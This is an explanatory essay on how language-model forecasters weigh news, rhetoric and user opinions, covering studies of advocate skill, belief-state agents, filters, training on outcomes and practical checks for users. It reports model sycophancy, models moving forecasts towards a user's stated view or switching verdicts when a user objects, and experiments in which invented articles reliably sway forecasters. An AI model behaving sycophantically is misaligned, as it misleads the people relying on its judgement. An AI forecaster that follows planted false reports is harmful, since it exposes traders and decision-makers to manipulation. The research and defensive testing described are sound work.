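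A fact can coincide with a market movement without being good evidence. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude's smaller questions had turned out, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped only modestly, although they had coincided with market movements nearly as large as those for Claude's. Many of GPT-5.4's questions were about announcements or statements of intent, which the researchers think are weaker evidence of the final outcome than concrete actions.

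### Strong and weak advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of an argument's content from that of the advocate's skill. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, read the facts and one argument per side before deciding. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if its identity made no difference.

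Across all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the large commercial judges (versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), it won 60% to 63% of the time. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, these judges sided with the stronger advocate 66% to 79% of the time.

The averages somewhat overstate the effect because they count whichever advocate finished ahead as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that ignored the arguments would produce a figure of about 54% by chance.

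A judge may also be little affected by the choice of advocate because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least affected judges, but 58% of its verdicts changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. For the large commercial judges, 11% to 18% changed.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether content explained the advocates' success by giving some of them a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, with only one side having the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but only 51% to 68% of the time, and only one result was statistically significant. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if it had been missing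 more of the good points.

The choice of advocate also usually swayed judges more in American cases than in Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that content matters, because models probably know more American law and can better judge the substance of an argument about it. But there were only five cases per country, so differences between the cases could explain the pattern.

These tests suggest that content had some effect, but Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much came from content and how much from rhetorical form. A summary of professional arguments may also help an advocate organise its case. Human assessments didn't settle the matter, because two law graduates agreed on the more persuasive argument in only 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. A cleaner test would have one advocate rewrite another's points without adding any.

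Because the cases had no agreed right answer, the experiment also can't show whether better advocates led the judges to worse decisions. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found in *MILLSTONE* that human-written arguments often changed nine models' positions on 107 contested issues, but these were matters of opinion, so their study has the same limit. Forecasting questions resolve, so researchers could have strong and weak advocates argue both sides of past questions and check whether the judge's Brier score improved.

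### When the user has a view

Who makes an argument can matter as much as what it contains. In another test, Suttle and Lillis asked the judges to decide cases without hearing any arguments, then showed them GPT-5.1's argument for the side they had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched sides in 11% of trials when it saw the argument alone and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. The extra switches look like deference to the user. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning switched slightly less often when the argument came from a user (11%) than when it saw the argument alone (17%).

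Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines it, for factual matters, as moving further towards a user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. By this definition some movement is warranted, and the hard part is deciding how much.

Many tests of sycophancy use factual questions, opinions or moral judgements, but *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes forecasts. The researchers asked nine recent models for the probability of seven developments, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040 or fusion power on the grid by 2050. In some prompts, the user claimed to work in the field and said they believed or doubted that the development was coming. For example, one user claimed to be a neuroscientist who expected a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease to arrive earlier than most people think. Each model answered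 each prompt 100 times.

The researchers measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. If a model's estimate is 40% without the comment and 46% after a believer's comment, it has moved 6 of the 60 points available, or 10%. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 1% to 7% of the possible distance towards believers and 22% to 34% towards sceptics. DeepSeek's model moved 46% to 51% in either direction.

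The larger response to sceptics may be partly justified. People who work in a field are often optimistic about it, so their doubts can be more informative than their enthusiasm. Suppose 80% of specialists are optimistic when a development is really coming and 70% are when it isn't. For a forecast that starts at 50%:

Believer: likelihood ratio 0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14, so the forecast rises to 53%

Sceptic: likelihood ratio 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67, so the forecast falls to 40%

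These moves cover 7% and 20% of the available distance, close to what the less sycophantic models did. The numbers are invented, but they show that shifts of this size aren't necessarily flattery. Moving half the available distance for any self-described specialist is much harder to justify.

An eighth question asked whether the AI bubble would burst within five years. When the user was about to invest in an AI company and needed the bubble to last, models lowered their estimates, even though an investment plan is hardly evidence about the bubble. In an earlier check, every model also lowered its estimate when the user planned to bet on a fall. So the models were responding to something irrelevant, but they weren't always telling users what they wanted to hear.

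This question counted for half of each model's overall sycophancy score, which ranged from 9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35% for the most sycophantic model. These scores don't show how common sycophancy is, because Phan and colleagues chose the seven other questions after seeing models' answers to them move in both directions. The models also had no news to weigh against the user's view, and no outcomes are available yet to judge which answers were better.

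A user may also influence a forecast merely by mentioning a number, an effect known as anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on anchoring. Some researchers found that it was weaker in larger models and models that reason at length, while others found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.

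*BASIL* separated sycophancy from ordinary deference by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of the same opinion attributed to someone else. The questions asked how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was culturally acceptable. For GPT-4o mini, another person's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and attributing it to the user multiplied them by a further 1.08, so most of the shift was ordinary deference. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, hardly responded to another person's opinion but roughly tripled the odds when the user held it.

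Agreeing with the user sometimes improved the models' updates. When a model had moved too little on the evidence and the user's opinion pushed it further the same way, it usually ended up closer to the answer its own probabilities implied. When it had moved too far, the same push usually increased the error.

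## Ways to tie the forecast to the evidence

Researchers have tried to improve forecasts by changing how a model keeps notes, how many articles it reads at once, which instructions and passages it gets, and how it is trained. They have mostly judged these changes by whether the average score improves. But a better score doesn't show that a system has become less sensitive to rhetoric, since it could also come from better searches or more caution overall.

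### A written belief after every search

Many forecasting agents add each search result to a growing transcript and give a probability only at the end. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy has the agent maintain a belief state, which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. At each step the agent reads the transcript, revises its belief state, explains why the probability changed, and chooses an action such as a search. The system then adds the belief state, the explanation, the action and its result to the transcript. The agent can take up to ten steps per run, and the final forecast averages five separate runs.

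One of Murphy's questions was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding that the president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. After several inconclusive searches, it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and submitted 28%. The site didn't make the change in time. The other four runs didn't take the fixed images into account, and the average was 57%.

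The step from 5% to 65% multiplied the odds by about 35, which is a lot for an order that doesn't bind a private website. The belief state recorded the jump and the reason for it, which didn't prevent the jump but lets a person check whether the evidence justified it.

Murphy tested the method on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. He reports the results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)). Higher is better, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50.

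| Model | Index without a belief state | Change with one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

Nearly all the improvement came on market questions, where the prompt included the market price. Copying that price would have scored about 81.5. Without a belief state, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4, so their research made them less accurate than the price they were given. With a belief state, the two Gemini models scored above 83. Separate runs on the same question also agreed more closely, with the typical spread for Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 9.4 points to 3.0. Perhaps writing down a probability at each step stopped the agent from moving away from the price for poor reasons. Murphy notes that it may also have led to better searches, which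 his set-up couldn't test.

The complete system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.3, compared with 70.8 for a system from Cassi AI and 69.9 for a baseline that used only market prices and base rates. Running it on all 400 questions cost about $250, or roughly 60 cents a question.

A belief state might also let an agent discard articles once it has taken notes on them, so that a forceful article wouldn't influence every later step. In a smaller test, an agent that kept only its latest belief state and newest search result scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for one that kept the whole transcript, though the difference could have been due to chance. Relying on notes also carries a risk, because agents in *FutureSim* sometimes treated their own earlier explanations as established facts.

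Notes are less clearly useful when an agent returns to a question weeks later. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 models forecast 230 events on several dates each, with or without a notebook carried over from the previous date. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24% but improved the Brier scores of only six models. Even without notebooks, forecasts improved as events unfolded, mostly on dates when the agents recorded more new evidence. The models therefore drew useful information from the news, but these scores don't show how much they also responded to its wording.

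### Asking for the likelihood ratio

The agent in Murphy's main system chooses each new probability by judgement. He also tried applying Bayes' rule directly, with the model supplying a likelihood ratio for each set of search results:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × sum of the log likelihood ratios

The factor α shrinks the total, because search results often overlap and adding them in full would count the same evidence twice.

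When Murphy asked the model directly for the log of the ratio, the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for an event counted against it. He doesn't give figures for how often this happened, but says the method did worse than the alternatives in every case.

A less direct method worked better. The model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical they would be if it weren't. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then divided the first by the second. Ratings of 8 and 3, for example, give 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4.

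He replayed the same searches for 80 questions and compared the methods. After conversion to Brier scores, where lower is better, the ordinary belief-state agent scored 0.088, the best version using explicit ratios scored 0.117, and keeping the starting estimate while ignoring the searches scored 0.136. The explicit ratios therefore captured some of the information in the searches, but much less than the agent's own judgement did.

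The best version used an α of 0.35, which reduces a ratio of 2.4 to about 1.4. Murphy chose that value on the same 80 questions, which favours the explicit method. When the model rated raw search results without its notes or earlier findings, the best α was only 0.05, which gives the ratings almost no weight.

Models can probably handle the multiplication. Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models combine reports almost perfectly when the prompt states how reliable and how dependent the reports are. It is harder to judge from an article alone how much more likely it would be to appear if the event were coming than if it weren't. Rating how typical an article looks could also allow rhetoric to influence the forecast again, which Murphy didn't test. For example, an article that calls a ban "inevitable" may look typical of a world in which the ban happens.

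### One article at a time

A model that reads many articles together can wrongly treat the amount of coverage as evidence and raise its estimate. Lu and Zhang, who documented this drift in small models, also tried a remedy in which the model forecasts once from each article and once with no article, and the system takes the median.

Suppose the forecast for a ban on mineral exports is 30% without any news, and the system finds five articles. One of them wrongly reports that the president has signed the decree.

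| What the model reads | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No article | 30% |
| Trade statistics | 28% |
| A history of the country's mines | 30% |
| A minister's speech | 33% |
| An official's hint | 35% |
| False report of a signing | 80% |

The median is 31.5%, while the average is 39%. The false report barely changes the median, and would change it no more if it put the chance at 99%.

However, this method would treat a true report of a signing the same way. The median would still be 31.5%, even though the right forecast might then be 80%. The method is least able to use decisive news when only one article has reported it, which is often how such news first appears.

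The median also doesn't combine independent evidence. Suppose five newspapers, each right 65% of the time, independently report that the ban is coming. Each report alone should raise the forecast from 30% to about 44%, and together they should raise it to about 90%. The median would stay at 44%, which is correct only if the reports are copies of one another. The model also can't connect facts from different articles, such as one reporting that a decree needs parliament's approval and another reporting that parliament is in recess until January.

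On ordinary news, the method improved the Brier score of Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster from 0.250 to 0.222. The same model scored 0.159 with no news, so taking the articles separately undid less than a third of the harm from reading them. The gain may be smaller for a strong model, which should have less upward drift to correct.

Lu and Zhang tested the method against misleading content. With it, one invented article raised the forecast by an average of 2.8 points instead of 13. But the article's claims were false as well as persuasive, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a true story told in overheated language.

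### Base rates and Bayes in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 ForecastBench questions. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

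| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose several answers, then choose the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

The two base-rate prompts helped significantly only in the simpler analysis, which overstates the evidence by treating every forecast as independent. Four models answering the same question are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Only the two harmful effects were significant in the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and models.

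The Bayesian prompt told models to begin with a prior and update it on specific information. It made their forecasts bolder, at an average of 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. But the models received no news to update on. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

They then tried longer prompts, including combinations of earlier prompts that had seemed to help, and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the longer prompts significantly improved accuracy. One written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several imagined conditions, made the Brier score worse by 0.023.

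The study doesn't show whether thinking about base rates protects a forecast from rhetoric, because its models read no articles. Lu and Zhang's experiment suggests the protection may be limited. Their forecaster with a base-rate prompt and a stricter choice of articles was more accurate than their basic one, but neutral articles moved its estimates further than they moved the basic one's.

### Removing doubtful passages

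A filter is meant to remove bad evidence before the forecaster reads it. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie had a model judge each of five retrieved passages separately, discard any it thought were invented, and forecast from the rest. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles. On stock questions, the share of opposing forecasts that reversed fell from 74% to 23%, close to the rate when no invented article was present.

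The filter also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles that the researchers had added for comparison. On days with no invented articles, it changed 27% of decisions. Rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points of the 27%.

Many of the extra changes made the system's forecasts more cautious. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough, and in the same direction, after filtering. A user might reasonably accept that in return for protection, but forecasts can also become more cautious because the forecaster no longer has the news it needs.

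Zhang and Stadie found that filtering out a third of the news caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary days, but their unfiltered forecasts picked the direction of share prices correctly only about 48% of the time. If the news wasn't helping those forecasts, removing some of it could hardly make them worse. Filtering might reduce accuracy much more on questions about a court ruling or a new law, where one fresh report can settle the matter.

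They also tested a form of separation, in which eight runs each searched a different part of the news archive and the system reported the median. Separation changed 21% of ordinary decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run, and cut the response to genuine fresh articles by about a third. Using the filter and separation together changed 29% of decisions and required 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. Someone determined to mislead a forecaster can defeat both methods.

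These tests used invented events, so they don't show how the filter treats style. It might discard true stories more often when they are written in dramatic language. If so, it would reduce the influence of rhetoric by discarding the facts that came with it. Researchers could test this by running plain and dramatic versions of the same genuine articles through the filter.

Another option is to keep a doubtful report but give it less weight. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts any event reported by only one source. The rule would let the supervisor in their version of the AIA Forecaster use the doubts it already records, with no extra model calls. Nobody has yet measured how much true early news the rule would discount.

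### Training on what happened

Training can change how a model weighs evidence. In the usual method, the model forecasts the same resolved question several times, and each forecast receives a reward based on the outcome. Training makes the higher-reward forecasts more likely. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the negative Brier score as the reward, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares that score with other scoring rules that also reward honest probabilities.

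Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts could, in principle, teach it to ignore rhetoric without anyone having to define rhetoric. If the predicted events happen no more often after forceful articles than after plain ones with the same facts, a model that raises its forecast because of forceful wording will receive less reward on average. The model could also learn that some wording is informative, such as the hedges that helped predict whether merger rumours came true.

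However, a single outcome can reward an overreaction. In the example of the signed decree, the correct forecast is 42%, but a model that says 69% will still get the better reward whenever the ban happens, which is 42% of the time. The overreaction reliably lowers the model's average reward only over many similar questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that these rewards give little indication of which search or inference was responsible for a good forecast. They may also encourage a model to settle for the base rate, or to learn reasoning that merely justifies what happened.

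The results so far are encouraging for accuracy. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched the news, read articles and forecast each event on several dates. They then tested it on later events from *Forecast-Dojo*. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the Brier score adds up the errors on all the answers, so the scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions.

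| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.626 |
| Best of the 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* | 0.546 |
| Market prices | 0.498 |

On a second benchmark, FutureX, training improved the model's score from 0.612 to 0.528 (lower is better). The trained model still did much worse than the market, but before training it had barely beaten a forecaster who gave every answer the same probability.

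*ALPHABET* divides a forecaster's error into two parts. The information gap is the loss from failing to find relevant evidence. The reporting gap is the difference between the model's forecast and the one justified by the text it found, so only this gap concerns how the model weighs what it reads. The researchers had one version of the model read evidence gathered by another and found that training had narrowed both gaps. A narrower reporting gap is better evidence than a higher overall score that a model can tell news from rhetoric, although the gap could also narrow because the model uses the facts better while still responding to tone.

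A technical choice in training can create overreaction. A common method divides each reward by how much the rewards vary within a group of forecasts. Suppose the correct probability is 30% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. A small change in the forecast then affects the Brier score more if the event happens than if it doesn't, in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing by the variation removes that difference. Using the formula in *ALPHABET*, the forecast that training now favours is:

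(0.3 / 0.7) / (0.3 / 0.7 + 0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 16%

The model would learn to say 16% when it should say 30%. With this division included, its probabilities got worse, but it picked the right answer about as often as before, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Other teams have trained models on outcomes too. The agents in *FutureWorld* generally became more accurate over eight days of this training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 questions and varied the number of news excerpts in each prompt from none to five so that the model would learn to cope with different amounts of news. This might also teach the model that finding more articles is not a reason to say yes, but the reported results measure accuracy and calibration, not this effect.

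Igoe and colleagues' study of biological hypotheses is still the most direct evidence that training on outcomes can correct how much a model changes its estimate, but the study did not expose the model to rhetoric.

### Training on the right update

A more direct approach is to train a model on the correct posterior instead of the outcome. This requires problems where the correct posterior can be calculated, such as games with known odds. In the decree example, the target would be 42% whether or not the ban followed, so a model that answered 69% would always be wrong and could never earn a better reward by luck. Qiu, Sha and colleagues call this Bayesian teaching, and conclude in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper that it enables language models to reason with probabilities.

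Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio for real news. A model trained on games could learn to combine evidence consistently but still be unable to judge how much an article should move its estimate, so it would apply Bayes' rule to the wrong likelihood ratios.

Training could address wording more directly. Researchers could write a plain and a forceful version of the same invented report, calculate one correct posterior, and train the model to give that answer to both. They would also need examples in which an official's tone does predict what the official will do, or the model might learn to ignore tone even when it is evidence. They could then test the model on real articles, in new wordings, about questions that have since resolved.

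## What this means for people who act on AI forecasts

An AI forecasting service's average accuracy can hold steady while its forecasts become much less useful, and someone choosing a service will probably look at that figure first. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie checked forecasts of share-price movements against what the shares later did, and split the questions by whether the invented article had pointed in the right direction.

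| Stock questions | Correct without the article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the right way (96) | 46% | 86% |
| Article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50% | 15% |
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because about half the articles happened to be right. On ForecastBench's stock questions, accuracy rose from 59% to 88% when the article was right and fell from 51% to 27% when it was wrong. Anyone who traded on these forecasts would in effect have been betting on the article writers' guesses.

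Any forecaster that responds to news will show some split of this kind, even with genuine articles. Whether the response helps depends on how often the articles are right. At the rates in the table, a forecaster would be correct 79% of the time if nine in ten articles pointed to the correct outcome, and 33% of the time if one in four did.

The damage also didn't show in the average because the models' forecasts were no better than coin tosses before they read the article. If a system that is normally right 80% of the time began following articles that were right half the time, its accuracy would drop to about 50%, and anyone tracking it would eventually notice.

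Users rarely act on forecasts for average questions. A company asks about an export ban because it has just seen a headline about one, so its questions tend to be the ones where a single new report matters most.

### When wording changes a decision

Suppose a manufacturer needs the mineral from the earlier examples. It can buy a stockpile for $40,000 more than it would normally spend, or wait and lose $100,000 if the government bans exports. It should buy if the probability of a ban is above 40%. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, use the same rule for investments, where an investor should go ahead only if the probability of success is at least the cost divided by the payoff.

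In the invented wording experiment, an official's hint produced a forecast of 34% in plain words and 45% in forceful ones. The company therefore waits if it reads the plain version and buys if it reads the forceful one. If 34% is correct:

Expected cost of waiting: 0.34 × $100,000 = $34,000

Cost of buying: $40,000

The forceful wording costs the company $6,000 on average. With the signed decree, the forecasts were 55% and 62%, so the company buys either way and the wording costs it nothing.

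Underreacting to news because it is dully worded can be just as expensive. If a dry official notice justifies a forecast of 55% but the model forecasts 35%, the company waits, at an expected cost of $55,000 instead of $40,000. A user who discounts every AI forecast that rises after a news report will sometimes make this mistake.

The Brier score hides how unevenly these losses fall. If the correct probability is p and the forecast is q, the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between p and the user's threshold, multiplied by the amount at stake. Users whose thresholds lie outside the range from p to q lose nothing. Averaged over users with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the loss from saying 45% instead of 34% is:

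(0.45 − 0.34)² / 2 × $100,000 = $605

The average loss across users with different thresholds for acting is half the amount the error adds to the expected Brier score, multiplied by the amount at stake. The manufacturer loses about ten times this average, while most users lose nothing.

### Forecasting with a model's help

People can consult a model without simply accepting its number, and researchers have tested whether this improves their forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six questions in November 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Others got the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

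Average errors were 24% smaller with the sensible assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could have been due to chance, and it depended heavily on one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the sensible assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one.

The biased assistant's success suggests that people don't simply copy bad advice. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it the refugee question directly, its answer was nearly six times the true number. Yet people who used it were about as accurate on that question as the control group. They may have rejected the number or received a different one in conversation. The researchers also limited the influence of extreme errors, which would hide some of the worst cases of copying. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*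 points out that the experiment doesn't show why the assistants helped.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked people in teams of three to forecast Polymarket questions, with or without a language model. Each person entered a separate forecast. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

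| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with access to a model averaged 13.6, hardly better than those without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%. If they told the model their guess first, sycophancy may partly explain their poor scores.

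Ming describes the study as a pilot, and the groups are small. She grouped people by how they had worked only after they finished, so their working styles may not have caused the differences. People who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Those described as adopting the model's answer can't all have copied it faithfully, because even the weakest model scored 7.1.

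*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also reports that people follow AI advice even when their own judgement would have been better, partly because of how they are rewarded. People can overreact to a model's errors, too. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers made larger adjustments after errors by an AI system than after equal errors by a traditional model.

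In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), legal reviewers followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them. A legal reviewer can check a recommendation against the case file, but someone reading a forecast about next month has no such record. None of these experiments showed people a forecast that a misleading or sensational article had moved, so we can't tell from them how often people would notice.

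One way to prevent copying is to have the person decide before seeing the model's answer. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and a model decide separately and a second person breaks any tie between them. Across six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

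The procedure works best when the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of those shared answers will be right. But if both have read the same forceful article, it may mislead them into the same wrong answer, and because they agree, nobody calls in the second person. Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors tend to be correlated on real forecasting questions. Telling the model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

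### Where people already act on them

Trading is the clearest current use of AI forecasts. According to Zhang and Stadie, forecasting systems are widely deployed on prediction markets, and Bridgewater runs its AIA Forecaster in production. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that one founder of a forecasting company told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the founders themselves, and people whose systems lost money would have had less reason to mention it.

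Many of the people who build AI forecasting systems have little idea how their systems respond to a given article. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 prize-winners from recent bot tournaments and found that builders tested their bots opportunistically and piecemeal, and often added complexity that didn't help. A buyer therefore can't assume that a system with a good record has been tested for whether rhetoric sways its forecasts.

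Using AI forecasts in policy and grant-making is still mostly a hope. In November Alexander suggested that people working on AI safety would be easier to persuade than politicians, so forecasts could quickly inform their policy and funding decisions. He also gave reasons for caution. Last summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem this year. These problems are a small set of famous math problems. He counts this among many forecasts that underestimated AI progress.

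Governments also need to forecast the effects of their policies, which is harder. A government considering a ban wants to know how it would change prices, but a model asked how high prices will be *if* there is a ban may give a high figure because governments tend to impose bans when supplies are already short. Vivid reporting about past bans could make it harder to separate the effect of the ban from that of the shortage, since such stories seldom describe what would have happened without a ban.

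As more money follows these forecasts, people have more reason to influence the news behind them. The most obvious beneficiary is a trader who already holds a contract and can sell it if a forceful story leads automated forecasters to push the price from 34 cents to 45 cents before anyone corrects the story. Similar schemes are older than language models. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake press release from 2021 about a partnership between Walmart and the digital currency Litecoin, which rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015 a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon raised its share price by 20%. A company or a minister could also benefit without publishing anything false, if describing a minor development dramatically is enough to move the forecasts that investors or officials read.

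### The case for using them anyway

Those two hoaxes also show that rhetoric sways people in markets, who are the alternative to AI forecasters. Investors overreacted to merger rumours long before chatbots existed, and forecasters in the Good Judgment Project moved their estimates more than they should have. The best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as highly skilled human forecasters, whom most organisations have never had available to consult. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks. A system he tried from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

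He had asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, a rival company's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. One question with no outcome yet is little evidence of accuracy, but many users would be glad to get an answer that close to an expert's.

These systems can also collect dull evidence that people may lack the patience to gather. A builder of one of the best bots told Dhawka and colleagues about a question whose answer was a number of cities. The bot loaded the relevant website, analysed an image of it and counted 29 dots, a figure it could not have got from the wording of a news story.

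A model's errors may be worse in one respect than a person's errors of the same size. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes replacing human judges with models as a move from idiosyncratic to systematic error. If a hundred analysts read an alarming article, some will overreact and others will dismiss it, and their average may be about right. If they all consult the same model, they may all overreact.

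### Checks before acting

The most useful extra run is a forecast without the new article, made in a fresh conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the system does its own searching, the user can limit the search to material published before the article. Suppose the forecast is 30% without the article and 45% with it. The article has multiplied the odds by 1.9. The user can then ask whether the article is almost twice as likely to appear if the ban is coming as if it isn't. If both forecasts fall on the same side of the user's threshold for acting, the article doesn't affect the decision and needs no further checking.

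When the article matters, the user can restate it plainly and ask again. The plain version should keep every figure, named source and hedge such as "may", and drop only rhetorical words such as "stunning". A person should write it or at least check it, because a model's summary may lose the hedges. In the manufacturer's case, the restatement would lower the forecast from 45% to 34%, and the company would not buy.

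Both comparisons need repeated runs to account for the noise floor. With the 5-point variation assumed earlier, an 11-point gap between two single runs could easily be due to chance, but the same gap between averages of five runs each probably isn't. Repeating the runs doesn't show whether the article is true or the forecast is correct, since every run may make the same mistake.

Nobody can check 212 sources, but usually only a few reports change the forecast. The user can find these by removing reports one at a time, then trace each back to whoever first established the fact. For the export ban, that means finding the signed decree, or the official who saw it, and counting all the stories based on that source as one report. Asking the model whether a report is genuine is a poor substitute, because the models that Zhang and Stadie tested also flagged nearly half of the real news.

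Users can compare a model's forecast with a market price or crowd forecast, provided that the model hasn't copied it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a system may find the price in its searches even when the prompt leaves it out. If the model and the market disagree, the user can show the model the price and ask what traders might have missed. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words executives would say in earnings calls, and found that models gave better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the price as a baseline to evaluate. Combining the price with the model's forecast improved the predictions. But the price is a weaker check in a thinly traded market, where it may have been set by a few bots that read the same article.

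Asking another company's model the same question is also a less independent check than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure overstates how much the models share faults, because even two perfect forecasters would have identical errors when an unlikely outcome occurred. The experiments with invented articles are more worrying, because models from five companies read the same false reports and all five followed them most of the time.
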